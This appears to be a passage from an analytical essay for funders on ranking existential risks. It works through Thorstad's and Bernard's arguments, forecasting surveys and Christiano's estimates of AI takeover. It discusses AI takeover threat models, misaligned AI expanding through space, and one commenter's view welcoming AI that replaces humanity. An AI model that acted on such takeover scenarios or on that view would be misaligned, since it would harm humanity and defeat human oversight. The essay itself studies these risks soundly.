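Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal to survive until Monday. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

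One suggested reason to expect the danger to pass quickly is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad considers what would happen if countries learned to act as one. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a unified humanity would have at most about seven times as much reason to reduce existential risk as either has alone. That is a large increase, but the risk has to fall 200-fold to get from 20% to 0.1%.

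A better argument comes from a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In the model, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model's danger comes from consumption, while the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since equipment that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. Even if it would be best for everyone to spend more on safety, each country would prefer the others to pay.

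Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it is less clear that a colony on Mars would be safe from a superintelligent AI that controlled the Earth.

### Would aligned AI end the danger?

Thorstad mentions another argument in a footnote and sets it aside: AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage all the other risks. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he had explicitly claimed only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak. Larks, another commenter on Harris's summary, objected that this leaves out the main reason most people have for believing in a time of perils. This is a fair objection to the paper's broader conclusions, because Thorstad shows how much depends on the hypothesis but doesn't refute the version that matters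 most to people who work on AI safety.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked what could keep existential risk at 10% per century forever. Once civilisation has discovered nearly all possible technology, new inventions can no longer take it by surprise, and it could build defences against every known threat. He put the chance that there is a threat nobody can defend against at perhaps 20%. This is a good reason to expect the risk to fall eventually, but it doesn't show that the risk will fall soon enough. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving for ten centuries.

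In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, examines the AI version of the argument in more detail. He divides it into four claims: existential risk is high and we can reduce it; aligned AI would make it very low and keep it there; the resulting future would be long and good; and that future has overwhelming moral weight. He then breaks these claims into 18 premises.

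Five of the premises concern whether aligned AI would end the danger. It would have to be able to handle every other existential risk, including wars between great powers, which AI might make more likely by speeding up arms races. It would have to stop anyone from deploying misaligned AI, perhaps through more surveillance than people would accept. It would have to stay aligned indefinitely. It would have to remain out of the control of anyone with bad intentions. Finally, there would have to be no fatal risk that neither we nor the AI had thought of, which Bernard considers the least plausible premise.

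Bernard concludes that it is reasonable to give the whole argument a low credence, and that anyone relying on it alone should be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%. To illustrate, he calculates that 18 independent premises have a 0.56% chance of all being true if each is 75% likely, and a 0.00038% chance if each is 50% likely.

If the five premises about ending the danger were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, there would be a 24% chance that all five were true. At 50% each, the chance would be 3%. These figures probably make the argument look weaker than it is, and Bernard warns against taking them seriously. The premises are not independent, because an AI system that can prevent every other catastrophe can probably also stop a misaligned rival. Some of the premises may also be unnecessary. Bernard agreed with a reader who pointed out that the argument works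 even if AI is the only existential risk.

Even a small chance that risk will fall later can make cutting it now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 3% chance that risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and that otherwise it stays at 20%. The 10% cut is then worth 0.03 × 20v + 0.97 × 0.1v, or about 0.7v, seven times as much as under constant risk. If the later risk were 0.01%, the cut would be worth about 6v. Almost all of this value comes from the 3% case. A funder who accepts the calculation is betting on a future they think probably won't happen, and people who distrust such bets will discount the result.

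The way a grant lowers AI risk also matters if aligned AI would end the danger. Suppose the development of superintelligent AI will kill everyone with 50% probability this century, and a safe future worth 1,000v will follow if it doesn't. Alignment research that removed the whole risk would gain 500v. A pause that delayed the same 50% risk until the next century would also cut this century's risk by 50 percentage points, but it would gain only v. If people used the pause to lower the risk from 50% to 40%, it would gain another 100v.

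### Errors in the usual calculations

Thorstad also argues that longtermists make mistakes in their arithmetic. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) starts with Bostrom's scenario in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, giving 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million of those lives.

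Thorstad objects that this is true only of cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in the billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about 1.8 in a million. (The paper gives 1.6, but the formula gives 1.8.) A reduction that sounds tiny may therefore require an enormous fall in the risk each generation faces.

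But the reduction has to be enormous only if humanity is otherwise almost certain to die out. If we have a 10% chance of lasting a billion years and face a 20% risk of extinction this century, cutting this century's risk by 8 in 100 million is enough to raise our chance of lasting that long by 1 in 100 million. So the objection is strong only if risk stays high rather than falling after a time of perils.

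A funder still faces an awkward choice of proxy. Risk this century is easier to estimate, but equal reductions in it can differ in value, as the pause example shows. Equal reductions in cumulative risk are closer to equal in value, but estimating them means predicting what thousands of later generations will do.

The next alleged mistake is to ignore background risk. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1% of its current level. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the cost is 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, which makes the expected future much shorter and raises the cost to $50. If the money also reduces biological risk in this century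 only, the cost rises to $250, compared with the roughly $100 he gives for the best global health charities.

The result again depends on later risk. If total risk falls to 0.1% after this century, the same spending buys a year of life for about $1.25. Thorstad is right that the original calculation leaves out something important, but correcting it doesn't always make biosecurity a worse buy than global health.

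Thorstad also accuses longtermists of confusing how many people a place could support with how many will live there. Will MacAskill has described a future with five million groups of ten billion people. But fertility is falling in most of the world, and Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if it settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, which is two or three such groups.

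One reply is that fertility might recover, or that people might create huge numbers of digital minds. Even a 1% chance of MacAskill's future is worth 50,000 groups in expectation. Thorstad accepts that digital minds could change the result, since their designers could make them want to expand. But if most of the expected value lies in digital populations, ensuring that they come into existence and do well may matter more than protecting human beings.

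This matters more for choosing between existential risk reduction and malaria nets than for choosing among AI safety grants. It also doesn't favor trajectory changes over risk reduction, because a short future makes both less valuable. If risk stays at 20% per century and v is the value of one century, making every future century 1% better is worth 0.04v, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v. If risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, the same changes are worth 8v and 10v.

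### The future that follows survival

So far we have assumed that a century has the same value whatever humanity survived to reach it. But the worlds that a grant saves may be better or worse than average. Suppose engineered pandemics are most likely in worlds where governments distrust each other and can't cooperate. If a grant prevents such a pandemic, the governments still distrust each other. An asteroid strike is equally likely in well-governed and badly governed worlds. If the average surviving future is worth 0.6 and the futures of badly governed worlds are worth 0.3, reducing pandemic risk by one percentage point is worth half as much as reducing asteroid risk by the same amount.

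Different ways of preventing an AI catastrophe could also lead to futures of very different value, even if they reduce the risk equally. Bernard points out that an AI which does what its developers intend might help them take a larger share of the world's resources without making anyone else better off. Even if humanity controlled AI democratically, people who agreed about preventing extinction might disagree about whether to settle space or create digital minds.

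A funder needn't adjust for every such difference. If estimates of how much a grant reduces risk are uncertain by a factor of ten, adjusting for a twofold difference in the quality of the future may not be worth much effort. The adjustment matters more when the grant itself affects who will control AI afterwards.

### Replacement by aliens or AI

If humanity died out, another intelligent species might eventually use the part of the universe that we would have used. Bernard notes that if their values were similar to ours, our extinction would destroy much less value than it seems to. He admits he is uncomfortable letting his priorities depend on something as abstract as the existence of aliens.

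The value of preventing extinction depends on what would follow it, which differs between threats. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and that after extinction there is a 50% chance of aliens creating a future worth 0.8. A pandemic that kills everyone then loses 0.6. An AI system that kills everyone might expand through space and keep the aliens out. If it does, and its future is worth nothing, the loss is 1, so preventing the AI catastrophe is worth two-thirds more than preventing the pandemic. If the AI's future is worth 0.7, the loss is only 0.3, and preventing the pandemic is worth twice as much.

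People disagree about whether an AI civilisation could be worth that much. In a comment on Bernard's post, Vasco Grilo writes that AI should have impartial values, not human ones, and that he would welcome AI that created the greatest possible wellbeing even if humanity went extinct. Most people would reject this, and an AI system that took over might care nothing for wellbeing, including its own. But someone who gives substantial weight to Grilo's view can't treat extinction by AI and extinction by disease as equally bad.

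### If the future is bad on balance

Surviving could also be worse than dying out, and Bernard lists some of the ways. People might take factory farming to other planets, or spread wild animals whose lives contain more suffering than happiness. They might create digital minds that can suffer and give them no rights, in which case there would be economic pressure to exploit them. There could be far more of these beings than humans.

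Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good future is worth 1, and a bad one is worth −3, because suffering can be more intense than happiness. If 20% of surviving futures are bad, survival is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. If 30% are bad, it is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and a project that lowers extinction risk by one percentage point does harm in expectation. The average value of survival changes from positive to negative at 25%, and nobody can estimate the proportion of bad futures well enough to be sure whether it is above or below that.

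That uncertainty is a poor reason to welcome extinction. People who survive can learn more about which futures are good and try to steer towards them, while extinction can't be undone. This argument assumes that the people in charge will want to know and will still be able to change course.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers both an empty universe and one full of suffering, and Bernard is surprised that people often don't separate the two. On the figures above, replacing an empty future with a good one gains 1, while replacing a terrible future gains 4. So if two grants each prevent existential catastrophe in one case out of a hundred, one could be worth four times as much as the other. Michael St Jules, commenting on the post, says he isn't sure whether alignment work makes futures full of suffering less likely overall. A project that does make them less likely is valuable whether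 survival is good or bad on average, so its value depends less on the 25% line than the value of preventing extinction does.

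## How existential risks are ranked and how stable the order is

A funder who wants to rank existential risks needs a probability for each one. There are no past existential catastrophes to count, so people estimate these probabilities from smaller or related events, models of how a catastrophe could unfold, or the opinions of experts and forecasters.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 estimates of this kind, covering 13 hazards. They rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness for policy, and every method scored low on at least one of these. About 45% of the sources, including every source that discussed AI, relied at least partly on opinion without pointing to specific models, data or arguments.

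### Estimating something that has never happened

In a reply to the review, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) points out that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how likely an event such as a nuclear war is, and on how likely that event is to be severe enough to count. Someone might put the chance of nuclear war this century at 30% and the chance that such a war would cause extinction at 1 in 300, which gives 0.1%. Someone else who accepted the 30% but put the second number at 1 in 10 would get 3%, which is 30 times higher.

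The simplest way to estimate the first part is from a base rate, or how often something has happened in the past. This works best for natural hazards. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century at less than 1 in 150 million, and he thinks the risk from comets of that size is similar. A reader who commented on the paper by Greaves noticed that these add up to about 1 in 75 million, while Ord's estimate of the existential risk from asteroids and comets is 1 in a million. Almost all of that estimate must therefore come from smaller objects or from doubts about the calculation, so it is mostly judgement, even though this is one of the best-measured hazards.

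Humanity's survival so far also limits how high natural risk can plausibly be. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 0.15% risk of extinction in each, we would have had only a 5% chance of getting this far. But nobody would be around to do this calculation if humanity had died out, and Beard and colleagues warn that this "anthropic shadow" can make the past look safer than it was. Short records are also misleading. In their example, an asteroid strike has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, so 100 years of data would probably contain no strikes. Counting near misses would give a better estimate.

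Base rates can support the claim that natural risks are small, but they tell us little about a new hazard such as advanced AI. For new hazards, researchers can break a catastrophe into steps that are easier to judge. Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four events that could lead to war from a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. If each of four steps is uncertain by a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. (Multiplying the four ranges would give a factor of 81, but all four errors would have to be large and point the same way.)

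In practice the uncertainty can be much greater, because people disagree about what to put into the model. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of the risk that research on dangerous influenza strains would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

A fault tree is a more elaborate model that shows which combinations of failures would cause a disaster. Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance is about 1 in 200. Bayesian networks can represent shared causes like this, but somebody has to supply a probability for each one. Both kinds of model can show which step a project would change, which may be more useful to a funder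 than the total probability of disaster.

Researchers estimate the risk from AI mostly by asking people. Averaging many opinions cancels out some individual mistakes, but not the ones everybody makes. Averaging can also cause confusion. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 50%, 20% and 1% respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives a 10% risk of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 5%, 10% and 0.9%, and the median of those is 5%.

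In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Beard and colleagues thought researchers should use this method more, especially for AI. A forecasting tournament scores people on questions whose outcomes can be checked, which identifies "superforecasters" who are consistently accurate. But their advantage shrinks for events more than a year away, and nobody can be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. A good record shows that someone handles probabilities carefully, but it is much weaker evidence that they know what will happen by 2100.

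Baum noticed that the methods that did best in the review were also the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox replied in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) that this trade-off is real, but that researchers could easily do better on both counts. For example, they could explain their reasoning and say how uncertain they are, which many of the researchers covered in the original review hadn't done.

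### Ord's table and the forecasting tournament

The best-known ranking of existential risks is a table in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives his personal estimates of the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He told readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise, and meant them only to show the right order of magnitude.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The table compares Ord's estimates with the tournament's median forecasts of human extinction by 2100. The expert forecasts for each hazard come from specialists in that hazard.

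| Hazard | Ord, existential catastrophe | Experts, extinction | Superforecasters, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord's estimate for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', partly because he includes catastrophes that people survive and looks about 20 years further ahead. But the experts and superforecasters, who answered the same questions, still differed by a factor of eight on AI and a factor of 100 on engineered pandemics.

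There is more agreement about the order. AI comes first in all three columns, and natural hazards come last. There is less agreement about the risks in between. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The experts thought engineered pandemics were about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to do so. AI's lead also depends on how bad the outcome has to be. For a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance and AI about 2%.

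Other lists also put AI near the top. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, combined predictions from the forecasting website Metaculus with some guesses of his own. He found that AI had about the same relative importance as in Ord's table, while synthetic biology had about a third as much. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were independent, because many of these forecasters had probably read Ord's book or at least knew its arguments.

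Newer forecasts of existential risk still differ widely. For *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. After weeks of discussion, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also checked the tournament's short-term predictions. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it about 9%. AI reached that standard. This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about what AI will be able to do, but a weaker reason to prefer the experts' estimate of extinction risk, because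 there was no clear relationship between people's short-term accuracy and how worried they were about the long term.

### The MIT Delphi study

A funder who has already decided to work on AI needs to compare risks within AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland that compares 24 of these risks, using a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries.

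The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. In the second and third rounds, they could see the panel's earlier ratings and comments before revising their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5:

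| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

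Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, but they refer to a much milder kind of catastrophe. A risk reaches the top level if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Covid-19 passed both numerical thresholds without destroying humanity's long-term potential. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030 for a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths.

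The study therefore doesn't measure long-term value. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, but on the study's scale it counts as much as permanent authoritarian rule, which could destroy most of the value of the future. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The five-year horizon also leaves out anything after 2030. The study offers almost nothing for the funder's digital minds proposal, because none of its ten categories of harm covers harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts for this reason, and they warn that its low ratings don't mean experts think it is unimportant.

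Press coverage left out some of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts put the risk of AI-enabled weapons and other mass harm at one in five, and described this as harm "that could kill millions". But an expert could have given the same estimate while considering only financial losses.

Adding the risks up would also be a mistake, because they overlap and are probably correlated. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The panel didn't estimate the combined probability of at least one catastrophe. It would be 85% if there were 18 independent risks, each with a 10% chance of causing one.

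The order changes with the measure. Competitive dynamics (companies or countries racing to build AI) ties for the highest average severity but ranks fourth by chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, that chance falls to 7%, below the 12% for environmental harm, which isn't in the top five. When the whole panel could choose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. Overreliance on AI was eighth on that list but twentieth by severity.

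### How often would the order be wrong?

We can test how much to trust a ranking by assuming the estimates are wrong by some realistic amount and calculating how often the order would change. Take two risks with median estimates of 1% and 0.3%. Suppose each estimate has a 90% chance of falling within a factor of ten of the right answer, so that the first risk is probably between 0.1% and 10%. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve).

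On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. A factor of ten is 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so each error has a standard deviation of 1/1.645 = 0.608. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of:

0.608 × √2 = 0.860

The gap between the medians is log₁₀(1/0.3) = 0.523, or 0.61 of these standard deviations, so the order is wrong about 27% of the time.

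If the medians are instead 1% and 0.001%, the gap is log₁₀(1,000) = 3, or 3.49 standard deviations, and the order is wrong about one time in 4,000. So errors that often reverse two neighbouring risks may almost never move a risk from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

We can apply this to Ord's table, although the lognormal is only a rough fit for AI because a probability can't exceed 100%. AI and engineered pandemics would be in the wrong order about 29% of the time, compared with 1% for AI and nuclear war and about once in 4,000 for AI and natural hazards. On the tournament's figures, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, so that order would be wrong about 20% of the time. AI's place above natural hazards is much more stable than its place above other dangerous technologies.

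Asking more experts helps less when they share some of their errors. If 100 experts each made independent errors of this size, the average of the logarithms of their estimates would almost always put the 1% risk above the 0.3% risk. But if half of the variance in their errors about each risk came from something they all share, such as having read the same papers, the average would still get the order wrong about 20% of the time, only a little less often than one expert would.

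The intervals in the Delphi study have the same limitation. If we treat the estimates as independent, the intervals imply about a 45% chance that dangerous capabilities and weapons are in the wrong order, and less than a 1% chance that dangerous capabilities and false information are. But the intervals only measure how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether such experts tend to be right. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

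An error that made every risk look ten times as likely would leave their order unchanged, but an error that affected only some risks could change it. Estimates for AI depend heavily on the judgement of people who chose to study its dangers, while estimates for volcanoes and asteroids draw on a physical record. If the sceptics in the 2025 debate are right that AI has a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, then AI drops to about the same level as nuclear war in Ord's table. It would still be about ten times as likely as natural hazards to cause one, rather than about a thousand times as likely, as Ord estimated. A mistake shared across the AI estimates could produce a difference that large, while independent errors almost never would.

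An unstable ranking can still be worth following. Suppose the funder can remove the same fraction of either the 1% risk or the 0.3% risk, and picks the one with the higher median. The funder will sometimes pick the smaller risk, but on average will remove nearly 90% as much risk as if they always knew which was larger. Picking at random would remove less than 60% as much.

### Why the likeliest risk may not be the priority

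Expected value depends on the mean probability, but most surveys report medians. When uncertainty is lognormal, the mean is higher than the median, and the difference grows with the uncertainty. A risk with a median of 1% and a 90% interval of a factor of ten either way has a mean of about 2.6%. A risk with a median of 0.3% and a 90% interval of a factor of 30 either way has a mean of over 2%. The two means are almost the same even though the first median is more than three times the second.

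Even the mean doesn't account for tractability or neglectedness. Saeri and colleagues describe their ranking as one of perceived danger, and they didn't ask which risks would be easiest to reduce. The difference between their two scenarios hints at tractability, since the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics is ten percentage points lower with mitigations. But the experts may have imagined different policies, and risks with higher starting estimates have more room to fall. The study also doesn't show what each policy would cost.

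Baum argues that quantifying a risk is important only if the result would affect a decision. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, we should take it whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. Similarly, if two teams want to work on the same AI risk, the funder can compare them by how much each would reduce it, as a fraction, for the same money, without knowing how large the risk is. Decision-makers may also learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number itself.

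The size of each risk matters more when the funder must choose between them. Suppose the first risk has a median of 1% and the second has a median of 0.3%. One grant would remove 1% of the first risk, and another at the same price would remove 5% of the second. Based on the medians, the second grant is better because it lowers total risk by 0.015 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for the first. But the first grant is better if the first risk is more than five times as large as the second, and there is a 42% chance of that with the same independent errors as before. This assumes that the funder knows exactly what fraction of each risk the grants would remove.

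## How definitions and question wording change a ranking

A ranking of risks can change even if nobody changes their mind about the future. People may mean different outcomes by "doom", and one person may give different probabilities for the same outcome depending on how the question is worded. Two different probabilities can both be right only if they refer to different outcomes.

### Several probabilities of doom

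In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, wrote that people often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. He thought the question had many versions with different answers. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out his estimates:

- He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. This combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those systems don't, but build smarter ones that do.
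- He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeovers account for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, account for 9.
- He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same ten years. He added 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

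The figures add up, and the 46% doesn't count deadly takeovers twice. But the 9% is first described as the chance that most humans die, then labelled "additional extinction probability" in the last sum. Christiano later explained that by "most" he meant more than half of humanity, and that he had been imprecise in treating this as roughly the same as extinction.

The difference between wrecking global institutions and killing everyone could be large. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. A process that wrecked global institutions would need some further way to kill all the survivors.

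The table shows how much each source of harm contributes to three possible proxies, using Christiano's figures.

| Source of harm | Most humans die | AI takeover | Future irreversibly messed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 22% | 22% |
| War, terrorism and other mass death | 9% | not counted | 9% |
| Other permanent mistakes | not counted | not counted | 15% |

Suppose three grants cost the same, and each removes a hundredth of the risk in a different row. If the funder counts deaths, the grant against war and terrorism ranks a close second and the grant against other permanent mistakes is worthless. Those two grants swap ranks if the funder counts ruined futures instead, even with the same beliefs about what will happen.

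Christiano warned that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. The gap between 11% and 9% in the first column therefore means very little. The 20% and the 46% differ because he was describing different outcomes, not because of this imprecision.

Headlines tend to drop the distinction. On a podcast, Christiano spoke of up to "a 50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, and of a 10–20% chance of AI takeover. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used the 50% in its headline. His views have also changed since then. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That sounds more worried, but it gives no number and describes another outcome,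 so it can't be compared numerically with his earlier estimates.

A forecast's time frame and conditions matter as much as the outcome it covers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects recent estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose Williams thinks there is an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%. His overall estimate would then be 40%, lower than Irving's.

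Christiano's estimates also show how much a condition can change an answer. He thought the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build would be about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected. He noted that "no effort" is hard to define, since companies have their own reasons to make products that work. The 35-point difference is closer to what a funder needs than either estimate alone, but it reflects everyone's efforts combined, and one more grant might add almost nothing.

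### How large a loss counts as a catastrophe

Mass death is at least easy to recognise. "Existential catastrophe" is much harder to pin down, and Greaves works through the options.

The simplest definition of catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. But humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe that matters for decisions. Extinction also needn't be a catastrophe if our descendants evolve into another species. Greaves therefore arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, it would not be a catastrophe if sentient AI systems killed every human and carried on without us.

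The definition also leaves out catastrophes that people survive, such as permanent totalitarianism or a nuclear war after which nobody ever rebuilds an advanced civilisation. To include these, Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. She suggests that "a large fraction" might mean 90%, but 50% would also be reasonable.

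A funder's ranking can depend on the threshold for how much of the future's value must be lost before a outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 2% chance that bad institutions become permanent and destroy 60% of the future's value, and a 1% chance of extinction. Bad institutions are then twice as large an existential risk as extinction if the threshold is 50%, but aren't an existential risk if it is 90%.

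A ranking also depends on whether we judge an event by how it turns out or by what we should expect when it happens. For example, a reader of *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* pointed out that whether a takeover by the immortal dictator ruins the future for good depends on the dictator's psychology, which nobody knows in advance.

Say there is a 1% chance of such a takeover. If it happens, there is a 60% chance that it destroys all future value and a 40% chance that humanity recovers completely. If we count only takeovers that turn out to be permanent, the existential risk is 0.6%. If we count any event that lowers the *expected* value of the future by more than half, the risk is 1%, because every such takeover lowers it by 60%. If the expected loss has to exceed 90%, the risk is zero, although whatever later made the regime permanent might count as a separate catastrophe.

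The expected loss is 0.6% of the future's value under all three definitions. A funder who multiplies each probability by the size of the loss therefore doesn't need a threshold, though they still have to estimate the loss.

Expected value can also fall because people learn something. In a case that Greaves calls Secret Lock-in, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. When the public finds out, the expected value of the future collapses, given what they know. It would be odd to call the discovery a catastrophe, because the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. Greaves avoids calling it one by considering what an event would cause and ignoring what it is evidence for.

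Funders who track P(doom) need to distinguish changes in the estimate from changes in the risk itself. A grant for tests that reveal a dangerous capability may raise everyone's estimate of the risk, even though the tests haven't made anyone less safe.

### Values inside the definition

Estimating what fraction of value an event destroys requires deciding what is valuable. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the usual definitions build in values that most people don't share. They trace these definitions to what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism (the view that we should aim for the greatest sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives) and transhumanism (the view that there is value in ways of living that go beyond human biology).

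Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is Bostrom's 2013 list of existential catastrophes, which includes failing to reach technological maturity because progress stops for good. By this standard, a nuclear war that soon kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find equating the two unintuitive.

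Cremer and Kemp also cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Total utilitarians are a smaller group within that. They accept that an unpopular view can be right, but argue that relying on one unusual view is risky when we are uncertain about morality and the decisions affect everyone.

Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 2% chance of extinction, a 3% chance of permanent tyranny and a 10% chance that technology stops advancing while people live well. Someone who follows Bostrom's list will put existential risk at 15% and make stagnation the top priority, while someone who would be content with the stagnant world will put the risk at 5% and leave stagnation out of the ranking.

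Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of catastrophes from the ethics of human extinction. This makes sense for estimating probabilities, because a researcher can estimate the chance that a war kills 90% of humanity without deciding how bad that would be. But a funder who has to choose between preventing the war and preventing a dictatorship also needs to judge which is worse, and research on how likely they are won't show that.

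Even measures that sound neutral, such as the number of deaths, depend on value judgments. Greaves notes that even how bad extinction would be is disputed. The answer depends on whether the loss of possible future lives matters, how much weight suffering gets compared with happiness, and what humans do to other animals. Some people who doubt that extinction would be terrible would still consider a permanent totalitarian regime a catastrophe.

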